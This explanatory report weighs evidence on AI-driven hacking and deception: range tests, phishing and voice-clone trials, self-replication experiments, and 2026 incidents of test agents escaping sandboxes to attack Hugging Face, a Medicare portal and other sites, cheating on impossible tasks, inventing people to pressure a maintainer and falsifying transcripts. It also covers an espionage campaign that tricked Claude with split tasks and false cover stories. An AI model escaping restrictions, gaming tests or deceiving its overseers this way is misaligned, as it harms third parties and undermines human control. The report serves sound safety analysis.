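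The experiment therefore found no verified gain from teamwork, but it was too small to rule one out. The figures are the best result for each arrangement, and eight of the ten single-agent runs with Opus 4.5 collapsed because of dropped connections and similar faults. The team's 14 verified flags are also hard to interpret, because reading the solutions might have helped the agents find later flags or used up time they could have spent on the attack. The researchers still chose the team arrangement for their later experiments on professional ranges because it let the agents coordinate across different parts of a network.

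The better model made more difference. Moving from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 raised the best single-agent score from 8 flags to 14, though the faults may account for part of the increase. AISI's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with the Astra models supports the same conclusion and is based on far more successful runs.

Supporting software may matter most for weaker models. Booz Allen tested nine American and nine Chinese models without supporting software, each issuing one command at a time, and only Claude Mythos completed the intrusion. But Booz Allen's ranking of the models did not hold once inexpensive software was added, according to the headline of The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. If that is true more widely, testing models without such software underestimates what an operator can do with a free attack framework and a mediocre model.

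A team of agents might do better than a single agent just because it uses more tokens, so a fair comparison would give both the same number. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per run. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues limited the hours, which if anything favours several agents working at once, and they still found no verified gain from using a team.

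This may not matter much to an operator with many targets, because ten agents can attack ten companies at once even if they are no better than one agent at attacking a single company.

### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI disabled safeguards for its December test. Ordinary OpenAI customers can't do this, but anyone can do it to an open-weight model. Defenders therefore have roughly until open models match closed ones to prepare.

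In July 2026, AISI put that delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the skill for that step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

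Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed by five months on the short tasks. But on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the strongest models for such work. Its lag on long attacks was therefore probably longer than the seven months in AISI's headline figure, though AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. Safeguards made little difference in either case. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, and the testers asked again.

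By December, the NCSC's Peter Haigh was citing a delay of four to six months. Help Net Security reports that he expected open models comparable with Astra to appear during 2027. His forecast depends on open models keeping up during a period of unusually fast progress. AISI had warned in July that its results couldn't be used to predict whether open models would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

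How far a model trails the best one in ability also depends on the pace of progress, not just on the delay in months. When progress is slow, a model six months behind may be almost as useful as the best one. In 2026, a similar delay could separate a model that stalls a third of the way through a weakly defended network from one that always takes over a hardened one. Operators who rely on open models, as many ARTEX users seem to, were probably well short of the December result when AISI published it.

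### Defenders, stealth and payoff

Few of these tests include a defender. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues placed defending agents in the same networks as the attacker. On a simulated company network of 30 machines, an attacker running Opus 4.6 captured 20 of 30 flags when there were no defenders. A single defending agent on one machine barely changed that result. When defenders controlled every machine, the attacker captured none.

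The defenders won mainly by blocking so much network traffic that no server could be reached. A company that did this to its web shop would block customers as well as the intruder. The score counted only flags, so it didn't penalise the defenders for making the servers unreachable.

The results on two professional ranges were more mixed. The defenders had a 30-minute head start and the administrators' passwords. In a military scenario, the attacker controlled all 16 machines without a defence and none with one. In a company scenario, the defence reduced the number of machines the attacker got into by 45% and slowed its advance to about a third of the speed. When a smaller model defended the company network, it noticed the attacker sooner but lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence. The organisations behind the study include Alias Robotics, which develops security agents, and the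 company that supplied the two ranges, so both have an interest in the conclusion that ranges need AI defenders.

Stealth is a related gap. In AISI's April tests, agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) tested agents on a set of networks and found that they were caught by honeypots, left signs that could alert defenders and performed inconsistently from one run to the next. The Astra models are newer than those agents and may be more careful, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours. If it set off an alarm early, a security team that investigated within an hour or two would have plenty of time to cut it off.

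Real networks are also messier than simulated ones, which could help either attackers or defenders. Zero Energy had no cloud login services, no staff and none of the forgotten old systems that real companies accumulate. These could confuse an agent, but a forgotten server is also an easy way in. Haigh said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He also thought that some British companies' networks might already fall to the newest models working without human help, and called this "perhaps likely".

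Zero Energy also stopped once the agent had the administrator's password data, well before any payoff. A thief would still have to find something worth stealing, get it out of the network and turn it into money. People chose the target, supplied the starting access and ended the test, so a successful run counts as an unattended stage among the five grades of autonomy.

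## Trials of AI deception on people and in simulated groups

Researchers can use a test network in place of a company's computers, but they test frauds and influence campaigns on volunteers because these schemes depend on how people respond. The trials measure small acts, such as clicking a link or installing a harmless app, and it is often unclear how well these predict large losses.

### Targeted phishing

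Phishing messages trick people into opening a harmful link or giving up a password. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) built a tool that automates spear phishing. It searched the web for each target, wrote a profile, composed an email and sent it, for about four cents. The same research and writing took the team about 34 minutes per person by hand.

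The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and randomly assigned them to four groups. The participants had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails but didn't know that the emails would imitate phishing or that the researchers would track their clicks.

| Group | Email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Ordinary spam, toned down until it passed email filters | 12% |
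| Human expert | One invitation to join research projects, sent to the whole group | 54% |
| AI alone | A separate email for each person | 54% |
| AI with a human editor | The same, with corrections where the editor wanted them | 56% |

The gap between the automated emails and the spam is too large to put down to chance. The tie with the human expert is less certain because, with about 25 people in each group, the true click rate for the automated emails could be between about 35% and 71%. The expert also wrote only one email, which suited the whole group because its members were all students or researchers. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the automated emails or the expert's would do better if the expert spent half an hour on each person, or if the audience were more varied.

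The tool produced an accurate and useful profile for 88% of participants. They had given their university and field when they signed up, which made them easier to find online.

*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reports a much larger test, in which about 9,000 employees of one university were sent emails that exploited trust between colleagues. Emails written by a language model worked as well as those written by professional communicators, and sometimes better, which makes the tie in the smaller trial more believable.

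The follow-up on older people is harder to interpret. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 senior volunteers, 12 of whom (11%) clicked. The trial had no control group, so we can't tell how many would have clicked on ordinary spam. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails and received up to three within a few days, which may have made them more careful.

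Some newer work measures ratings instead of clicks. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) used a model to generate about 18,000 emails from the public Instagram posts of 200 people. Ten to fifteen posts per person were enough. A typical email used only one or two real details about its target, and the model made up the rest. Readers rated these emails as less suspicious than real phishing messages, but the team never sent any to their targets, who may react quite differently from people judging someone else's email.

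### Phone calls

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built ViKing, a system that runs an entire scam call. It dials the number, transcribes what the person says, has a language model write a reply and speaks the reply in a ready-made synthetic voice. The researchers asked 240 people to play employees who knew some of an invented company's secrets. ViKing got sensitive information from 52% of them, and each success cost $0.50 to $1.16.

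The four groups in the trial received different levels of warning. Of the people with no warning, 77% gave away sensitive information, compared with 33% of those with the strongest warning. This drop is more informative than the overall rate because the secrets were invented, so participants lost nothing by revealing them, and someone playing an employee might think the task was to be helpful. ViKing called all four groups, so the trial doesn't show whether a human caller would have done better.

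### A week of conversation

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer befriends a stranger, spends weeks building trust and then steers the victim to a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested the trust-building stage. For seven days, 22 participants texted with two partners on WhatsApp. They believed both were people, but one was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

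The agent needed a lot of supporting software to pass as a person. It split its replies into short bursts, added typos and delays, went offline at night and sometimes restarted a conversation after a silence. It summarised each day's chat to refer back to later. It also had instructions to deny being an AI.

Participants trusted the agent more than the human partner (p = 0.007 for the overall score). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and was not statistically significant for reliability. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% (about ten people), compared with 18% (about four) for the human partner.

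The result for the app is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The agent recommended a productivity app and the human partner recommended a puzzle app, so some people may have preferred one of the apps. Of the 22 people, ten installed the agent's app and four installed the human partner's. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant, but by the usual exact test for paired answers, it is significant only if all four who installed the human partner's app also installed the agent's.

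The human partners were university recruits, not scammers. They had six hours of training and did the chatting as part of their normal work. Participants sent 70–80% of their messages to the agent, and several described it as attentive or a good listener. Its advantage may therefore have come mostly from unlimited time and attention, which would be as useful to a scammer as skill at lying.

After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. But participants may also have noticed the differences during the week and had no reason to act on them. If so, a warning might protect people from such an agent, as it did with ViKing.

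Ten of the 32 people who started the study dropped out because of the time it took or a lack of interest. The others had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. A real scammer has to persuade strangers to spend that time when they can stop replying at any moment, and the trial didn't test whether an agent can do this.

### Cloned voices and swapped faces

A cloned voice has to sound like a particular person and also sound human. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested these two qualities separately, using commercial clones of 220 speakers. In the test of identity, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they judged both to be the same person about 80% of the time. They rarely judged two similar-sounding real people to be the same person.

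In the second test, 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. They did better on longer clips, and the average clip lasted only about five seconds.

Other listening tests have given similar results. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), listeners in one large experiment spotted 73% of fakes, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found that clones could sound as real as human voices to groups of 50 listeners. But the researchers had removed breaths and clicks from all the recordings, and those sounds might have helped listeners tell clones from human voices.

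*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used scam scripts instead of neutral sentences. Its 22 listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. However, the clips came from two synthetic voices and two human ones, and the human speakers were reading a script with the "ums" written in, so they may have sounded less natural than most people do on the phone. The synthetic voices were generic, so the test doesn't measure how well a cloned voice passes for someone the victim knows.

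These listeners were judging strangers. A mother knows her son's voice much better, which might help her notice a clone or might make her more willing to believe it. In the tests of whether a voice was real, researchers also told listeners to look out for AI, which a scammer wouldn't do. But a suspicious relative can hang up and call back.

Most of the evidence on faces comes from recorded material. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of still images and concludes that untrained people do little better than chance at spotting high-quality fakes. *Is this real?* also found that people performed at chance on still images, but they did better on videos, probably because movement gives more clues. A live face swap has to keep up with the person's movements, so results for photographs probably overstate how well it would deceive someone on a call.

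*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested live face swaps in 108 sessions with six people, two real-time tools and 24 borrowed identities. It measured whether software detected the swaps better when the person on camera had to turn their head, change expression or cover part of their face. Some of these challenges improved detection little or not at all. The test concerned automated identity checks, so it can't show whether a colleague on a video call would notice the swap.

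### Changing people's minds

The trials that bear on influence campaigns are much larger. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either chatted with Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that favoured one side. In every chat, the model had a hidden goal and instructions either to use manipulative tactics or not to deceive.

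On public policy, both versions of the model changed opinions more often than the cards did. They also made people more willing to sign a petition, but not significantly more likely to donate money. In the investment studies, people who had talked to the model were more likely to change their choice and to stake a small bonus on it. Investment was the only one of the three areas where the model clearly affected what people did with money. The health results were mixed, and the version instructed not to deceive was less effective than the cards at strengthening existing views.

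On public policy, the model was about equally effective whether or not it was instructed to manipulate people. With those instructions, 30.3% of its replies contained a tactic such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% without them. If that holds in real campaigns, a platform that looks for manipulative language will miss a lot of effective propaganda.

The comparison with cards shows that a conversation can be more persuasive than a page of text, but not that a model is more persuasive than a person or that a false identity helps. Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures.

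### Groups of agents in simulated societies

None of these trials had a group of agents target the same person. Testing that on a real platform would mean running a real campaign, so researchers use language models in place of the public. In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built a social network of agents, with 100 acting as ordinary users and ten as fraudsters. The fraudsters could post, comment, befriend users in private messages and ask them for money. They shared the goal of defrauding as many users as possible, but each could decide how to act.

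Ren and colleagues measured the effect of coordination by turning the fraudsters' private channel on and off. Ten agents running the model DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 17% of the users without the channel and 41% when they could use it to share information and plan together. The share of private conversations that ended in fraud rose from 35% to 60%.

Coordination seems to have worked partly by helping the fraudsters reach more users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in slightly more of its private conversations than DeepSeek-R1 (64%) but defrauded only 17% of the users. The DeepSeek agents posted and commented much more, including on one another's posts, which kept their posts visible. DeepSeek-R1 also did better when it persisted, succeeding in 11% of five-round conversations and 60% of forty-round ones.

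Banning agents worked better than warning labels. A monitoring model read public posts and comments, gave each account a risk score and banned the riskiest. It caught about three-quarters of the fraudsters running on DeepSeek-V3, a model less successful at fraud, and banned no innocent users. The share of users defrauded fell from 15% to 3%, so the remaining fraudsters didn't make up for those banned. Warning labels reduced the share only to 10%, and the fraudsters' success rate in private chats rose slightly.

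Banning would probably work less well on a real platform than in the simulation, where the fraudsters couldn't act outside the network, for example by buying new accounts to replace banned ones. Ren and colleagues also did not report testing bans on the DeepSeek-R1 agents, which coordinated most closely.

The biggest problem is that language models play the victims. When Ren and colleagues used stronger models for the ordinary users, the share defrauded by DeepSeek-V3 fell from 11% to 4% and then to 1%, so the results depend heavily on how gullible the chosen model is. Results also varied for the same pair of models, with different parts of the paper reporting 11%, 12% and 15%. The jump from 17% to 41% is well beyond that variation and is reasonable evidence that coordination can help fraudsters, but it doesn't show how much coordination would help them against people.

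Simulations of propaganda have the same limitation. Ren and colleagues cite one in which large populations of agents spread misinformation on virtual platforms, and researchers studied how the agents adjusted to regulation. Such work can reveal tactics that platforms should look for, but it can't confirm the persona-swarm scenario, because that scenario requires real people to change their beliefs.

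Recent simulations of individual scams also use models as victims. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), models played both the scammer and the victim in a marketplace scam, and no money changed hands. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) acknowledges that such role-play can't fully capture how people behave, since people have emotions and can act outside the conversation.

### From volunteers to victims

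Real messages also have to get past filters. Heiding and colleagues had to rewrite their control email because mail programs kept blocking it, and they sent the others in small batches so that they wouldn't be blocked too. They also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a filter, and it flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. With only 18 legitimate emails, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 15%, so the test doesn't show that such a filter is usable.

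Not every click leads to a loss, either. Suppose filters stop 90% of an operator's emails, 54% of the rest get a click, and 5% of those clicks lead to someone losing money (only the 54% comes from a trial). Then 10,000 emails produce 27 victims, a success rate of about 0.3% rather than 54%. But at four cents an email, each victim costs the operator about $15, so the fraud could still be very profitable.

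Some stages of a long deception can run with little or no human involvement. In the phishing trial, people chose the targets, then software researched them and wrote to them. ViKing handled whole calls after a person supplied the number, the false identity and the goal. Gressel and colleagues' agent built trust for a week, while staff checked the chats twice a day for signs of distress.

The trials haven't shown an agent keeping up a relationship for months, appearing on live video as someone the victim knows, or persuading a person to hand over large sums. Ren and colleagues' agents did get victims to pay, but those victims were AI models. None of the trials covered moving the stolen money.

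Criminals have also left the last stage to people. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, and the interviewees consistently described senior staff taking over once a victim was ready to invest. But in one operation of about 300 people, 87% worked on first contact and building trust. A gang could therefore replace most of its workforce with AI agents that never ask for money.

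## Agents with no operator behind them: replication tests and accidents

A gang that replaces its workers with agents still has to pay for the computers they run on. Agents with no operator would have to get computing power themselves, using money or someone else's access. They would then have to copy the model and its software onto new machines, keep running there, and avoid being removed by the machines' owners.

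Researchers have tested replication directly by telling agents to copy themselves. Most of the evidence on the other steps comes from accidents in 2026 in which agents under test attacked outside systems.

### Replication in the laboratory

RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025, covered four groups of skills: obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights (its parameters), setting the model up on new computers, and persisting there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families. The scoring was generous, because a model passed a task if any of ten attempts succeeded. No test required a model to combine these steps. Also in 2025, Pan and colleagues got an open-weight model to copy itself in 70% of attempts, but they gave it access to the second machine beforehand.

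*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested breaking in and copying together. The agent started on one machine with instructions to break into another, take its login details and install a working model there, along with the agent software and the same instructions. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | Model it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies |
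|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 124 | 77 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 59 | 11 | 16 |

Excluding refusals, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs, compared with 6% for a model released nine months earlier. Claude and GPT could not copy themselves because their developers don't release the weights. Both instead installed a weaker open-weight model, which would have had to continue on its own.

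The Qwen models copied themselves in some runs. Qwen3.5-122B took full control of the target in 64% of the runs it didn't refuse, but made a working copy in only 19%. It failed most often when the agent that had broken in handed over to a second agent, which often couldn't find the model's files. The much smaller Qwen3.6-27B made a working copy in 33% and needed only one data-centre processor.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate was 9% at the second machine and 6% at the third. In a separate demonstration, they gave Qwen3.6-27B one set of instructions on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, from there to Finland and then to India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help. The researchers then stopped it.

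The targets were very artificial. Each ran a small web application with one easily exploited flaw and no defences, and had a processor that could run the model. The researchers had also set up each machine so that the agent could find the next one. The test shows that some models can do the whole sequence when every target is suitable, but it did not measure how often they would find a suitable target on the internet.

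It also doesn't show that a model would copy itself without being told to. Air and colleagues, however, cite earlier work in which more than half of the tested models tried to when researchers put them under operational pressure and gave them access to a computer cluster. OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on whether a model can copy itself, and Anthropic has dropped this ability from the list of those that trigger its stricter safeguards.

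### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well agents running on several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced the models' safeguards and meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got around both restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never intended to release.

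About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat.

Accounts of the agents' motive changed over the summer. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had wanted the test's solutions. METR concluded they mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked, since they already had the answers. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

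The intrusion lasted about four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July, and ended after Hugging Face's security team cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. By then, many of the agents had stopped because their test runs had ended, for reasons METR couldn't establish. Others turned to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster before the company began stopping the runs on 19 July.

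OpenAI says the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. They also used login details they had found online to get into four accounts on other services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models or datasets.

A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to the message board on 27 June, but staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the company rebuilt the system that hosted the board, incidentally erasing it. Within days, agents in a new round of tests had made another. These new runs faced similar obstacles and found a similar way round them, so the second board isn't evidence that the earlier agents had survived.

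METR's investigation is the best outside check on this account, but its three investigators, one of them from Redwood Research, spent only six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. The investigators also had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

### The Australian health portal

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. As part of an internal test, the company had asked it to research spending on medicine. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles saying the agent decided to "scale the fence" when the portal refused it some information.

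Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, puts the break-in at around 4 to 5 am. OpenAI told the agency responsible that the agent had read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, deleted data or kept its access. Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

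The Australian government was angrier about the delay. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but didn't report it until 10 September, twelve weeks after the break-in. It sent the report to an email address meant for tips from the public. The government hadn't noticed anything, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that it might never have found out if OpenAI hadn't told it.

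The number of affected sites also grew. In September, Marles said that the agents' contact with three other government websites appeared to be normal. By October, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. The cases with names and dates are probably a small part of the total.

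### Gemini and other models under test

Google's Gemini broke into the systems of three companies in May. It stopped each time once it had determined that the company was real, according to Google's statement to the Wall Street Journal, which the programmer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. Google said the companies suffered no harm. The quoted passages don't give the length of the intrusions. Google had known about the intrusions since July but confirmed them only in September, after the newspaper asked.

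The testing company Irregular ran that evaluation and others in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI got into real organisations' systems. In those three companies' cases, a set-up mistake had left the models able to reach the internet. OpenAI says Irregular told it of incidents involving other labs in the same testing environment. So four AI companies had similar accidents partly because they shared a supplier.

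Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had reached real organisations. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data and carried on after recognising that the system was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran in the hour or so before it was taken down. A newer internal model broke into one company's systems and stopped when it realised its mistake.

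Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That seems fair for the newest model but less fair for Opus 4.7, which had the information it needed to stop.

AISI had an accident in its own tests, in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. Its *Incident Report* records 19 unauthorised actions by agents in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm and stopped every run within an hour of discovering the activity.

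AISI's figure is about 8% of runs, while Anthropic's is about one in 23,500. AISI's tasks were hard, some appeared to have no legitimate solution even though they did, and every agent had internet access. Neither figure can be applied to ordinary use, where safeguards are on and people rarely ask a model to break into something.

In response, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for strong safeguards, real-time oversight and plans for unexpected behaviour, and warned that detecting incidents afterwards would not be enough. In the Australian case, detection took weeks and notification took longer, which supports his warning. He also told organisations to keep to established security practice, which would have helped with the weak passwords in Anthropic's cases but much less with the previously unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited.

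### Self-hosted assistants and hidden humans

Many people run general-purpose agents on their own computers, using free software such as OpenClaw, and connect them to their email and other accounts. Incidents with these agents are much harder to check because no company has a full record of what the agent did and what its owner told it.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an unnamed AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The user had wanted the classes but hadn't explicitly approved the method.

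A case from February 2026 is less clear. According to AI Frontier's *Rogue Agents, Gemini Deep Think, and Safety Under Pressure* (2026), an agent offered code to matplotlib, a program for drawing charts, and published a blog post shaming the maintainer who had rejected it. This anonymous newsletter is a weak source. It also mentions an agent that published a hostile article about someone, which may be the same event. Even if the details are right, the agent's owner could have requested the post or written it.

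On 16 July, before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face correctly concluded from thousands of rapid actions across many short-lived machines that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion. But it assumed an attacker was behind the agents, and it reported the incident to law enforcement. Traces on a victim's machines can show that software carried out an intrusion, but they usually can't show whether a person intended it.

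The instructions and the agent's reasoning are better evidence. OpenAI's transcripts show agents remarking that the attack was probably unauthorised, then continuing because of what another agent told them. Even these records need some caution, because METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

Investigators without access to transcripts have to use public traces. In September, researchers reported that OpenAI agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history. Fortune (2026) adds that the posts stopped abruptly after visits linked to OpenAI, and the researchers inferred that staff had shut the agents down. OpenAI has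 since acknowledged the episode. The sudden stop suggests that someone still had control of the computers.

Bollinger and colleagues give their highest ratings to conversation records that users share publicly and to signs that an agent did far more than its task required. But a user can leave the incriminating instruction out of a shared record, and an investigator can't judge what was excessive without knowing the task. Hugging Face, for example, could see a sophisticated intrusion but had no way of knowing that its purpose was to pass a test.

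### What a lasting population would still need

A population of agents that nobody runs can last only if each copy makes, on average, at least one more before someone removes it:

new copies per copy = a × p

Here a is the number of machines that a copy attacks before it is removed, and p is the chance that an attack produces another working copy. At Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate, a copy would have to attack just over three machines. At the 6% rate for the third machine in the chain tests, it would have to attack about 17.

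On the real internet, p would be far lower, because most machines have neither a suitable processor nor a flaw that the agent can exploit. Suppose that one reachable machine in 1,000 has both (an invented figure) and that the agent succeeds on a third of those. Each copy would then need about 3,000 attempts for one success. Software could make that many attempts, since Anthropic's internal model scanned roughly 9,000 targets in the incident where it broke into one company. But the supply of suitable machines would shrink as copies occupied them and owners patched the flaw. Owners may also notice someone else's model running on their expensive processors.

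Computing power seems to be the largest gap. OpenAI's agents used other people's accounts to relay traffic and store data, which takes much less computing power than running a model. The models ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, so the company could end the activity by stopping the runs.

An agent could rent computers instead of breaking into them, but it would need money. During Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 tried several ways to get money for a phone number and failed at all of them, then found a free service that didn't require a phone number. People running one campaign covered their agents' costs with stolen keys, but none of the accidents involved an agent paying for its own computing.

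The agents did show some ability to continue after interference. When moderators deleted pages on the German wiki, one agent directed the others to a backup page. In AISI's tests, an agent left accounts and instructions on a public site, and later agents found and used them. Work could therefore outlast a single agent without any agent copying itself, but only because the testers kept starting new ones.

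They also had no reason to go on indefinitely, because their aim was to finish a test, and several stopped when they identified a target as real. The agents in the replication experiment had a more lasting aim, because each copy received the original instruction to make another. A population that nobody runs would therefore most likely begin with a person who releases an agent with that instruction on purpose and then loses control of it or stops paying attention. That person would need only an open-weight model and enough suitable targets, and wouldn't have to wait for a model to escape on its own.

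## Case reports of intrusions run by agents

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and nobody had asked them to break into anything real. Criminals and spies have also sent agents against real targets. Reports of these cases usually describe the agents' actions in detail but identify the people behind them with less certainty.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

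In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the Chinese state sponsored the group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

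A person began each attack by entering a target. The group's framework then split the intrusion into small tasks for separate Claude agents, so that each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude mapped networks, looked for flaws, and wrote and tested exploits, mostly with ordinary open-source tools. It then waited for a person to approve the break-in. People also approved using stolen passwords to go further into a network and decided which data to take. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic wrote that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

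Those approvals make this a supervised operation. Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of requests that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, but it didn't define a unit of work. The human share looks smaller when measured in time, at roughly 3–5% in two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes.

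However, the operators may have done more than Anthropic could see. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic's logs would not show any checking they did outside Claude.

### What the critics wanted to see

Anthropic's report named no victims and included no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, which other defenders could use to search for the same intruder. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Dan Tentler, who runs the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get such good results from a model that often refuses or frustrates everyone else. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, which first stated that the agents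 made thousands of requests per second. They had made thousands of requests, often several per second.

The full report offers an answer to Tentler. In it, Anthropic says that Claude complied because the operators lied about who they were and hid the purpose of each task, and that even then only a few of the 30 or so attacks succeeded. Anthropic also said that it had shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, which may have helped the victims but didn't let outsiders check its account.

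Indicators of compromise wouldn't have settled the argument about autonomy, because they can't show whether a person or an agent chose the commands. Extracts from the session logs would have been much better evidence, but Anthropic didn't publish any. The best support for Anthropic's account came in 2026, when other investigators recovered attackers' files and found agents doing similar work. These findings make the method Anthropic described more believable, but they don't confirm the percentage or the link to China.

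### Malware that consults a model, and an AI-written zero-day

Some malware now contacts a language model while it runs. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first such families it had seen, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, and called the technique nascent. PROMPTSTEAL is Google's name for the Russian-linked malware LameHug. These programs use a model to generate commands or to produce code that is harder to detect. Unlike a full agent, they don't need the model to plan an intrusion.

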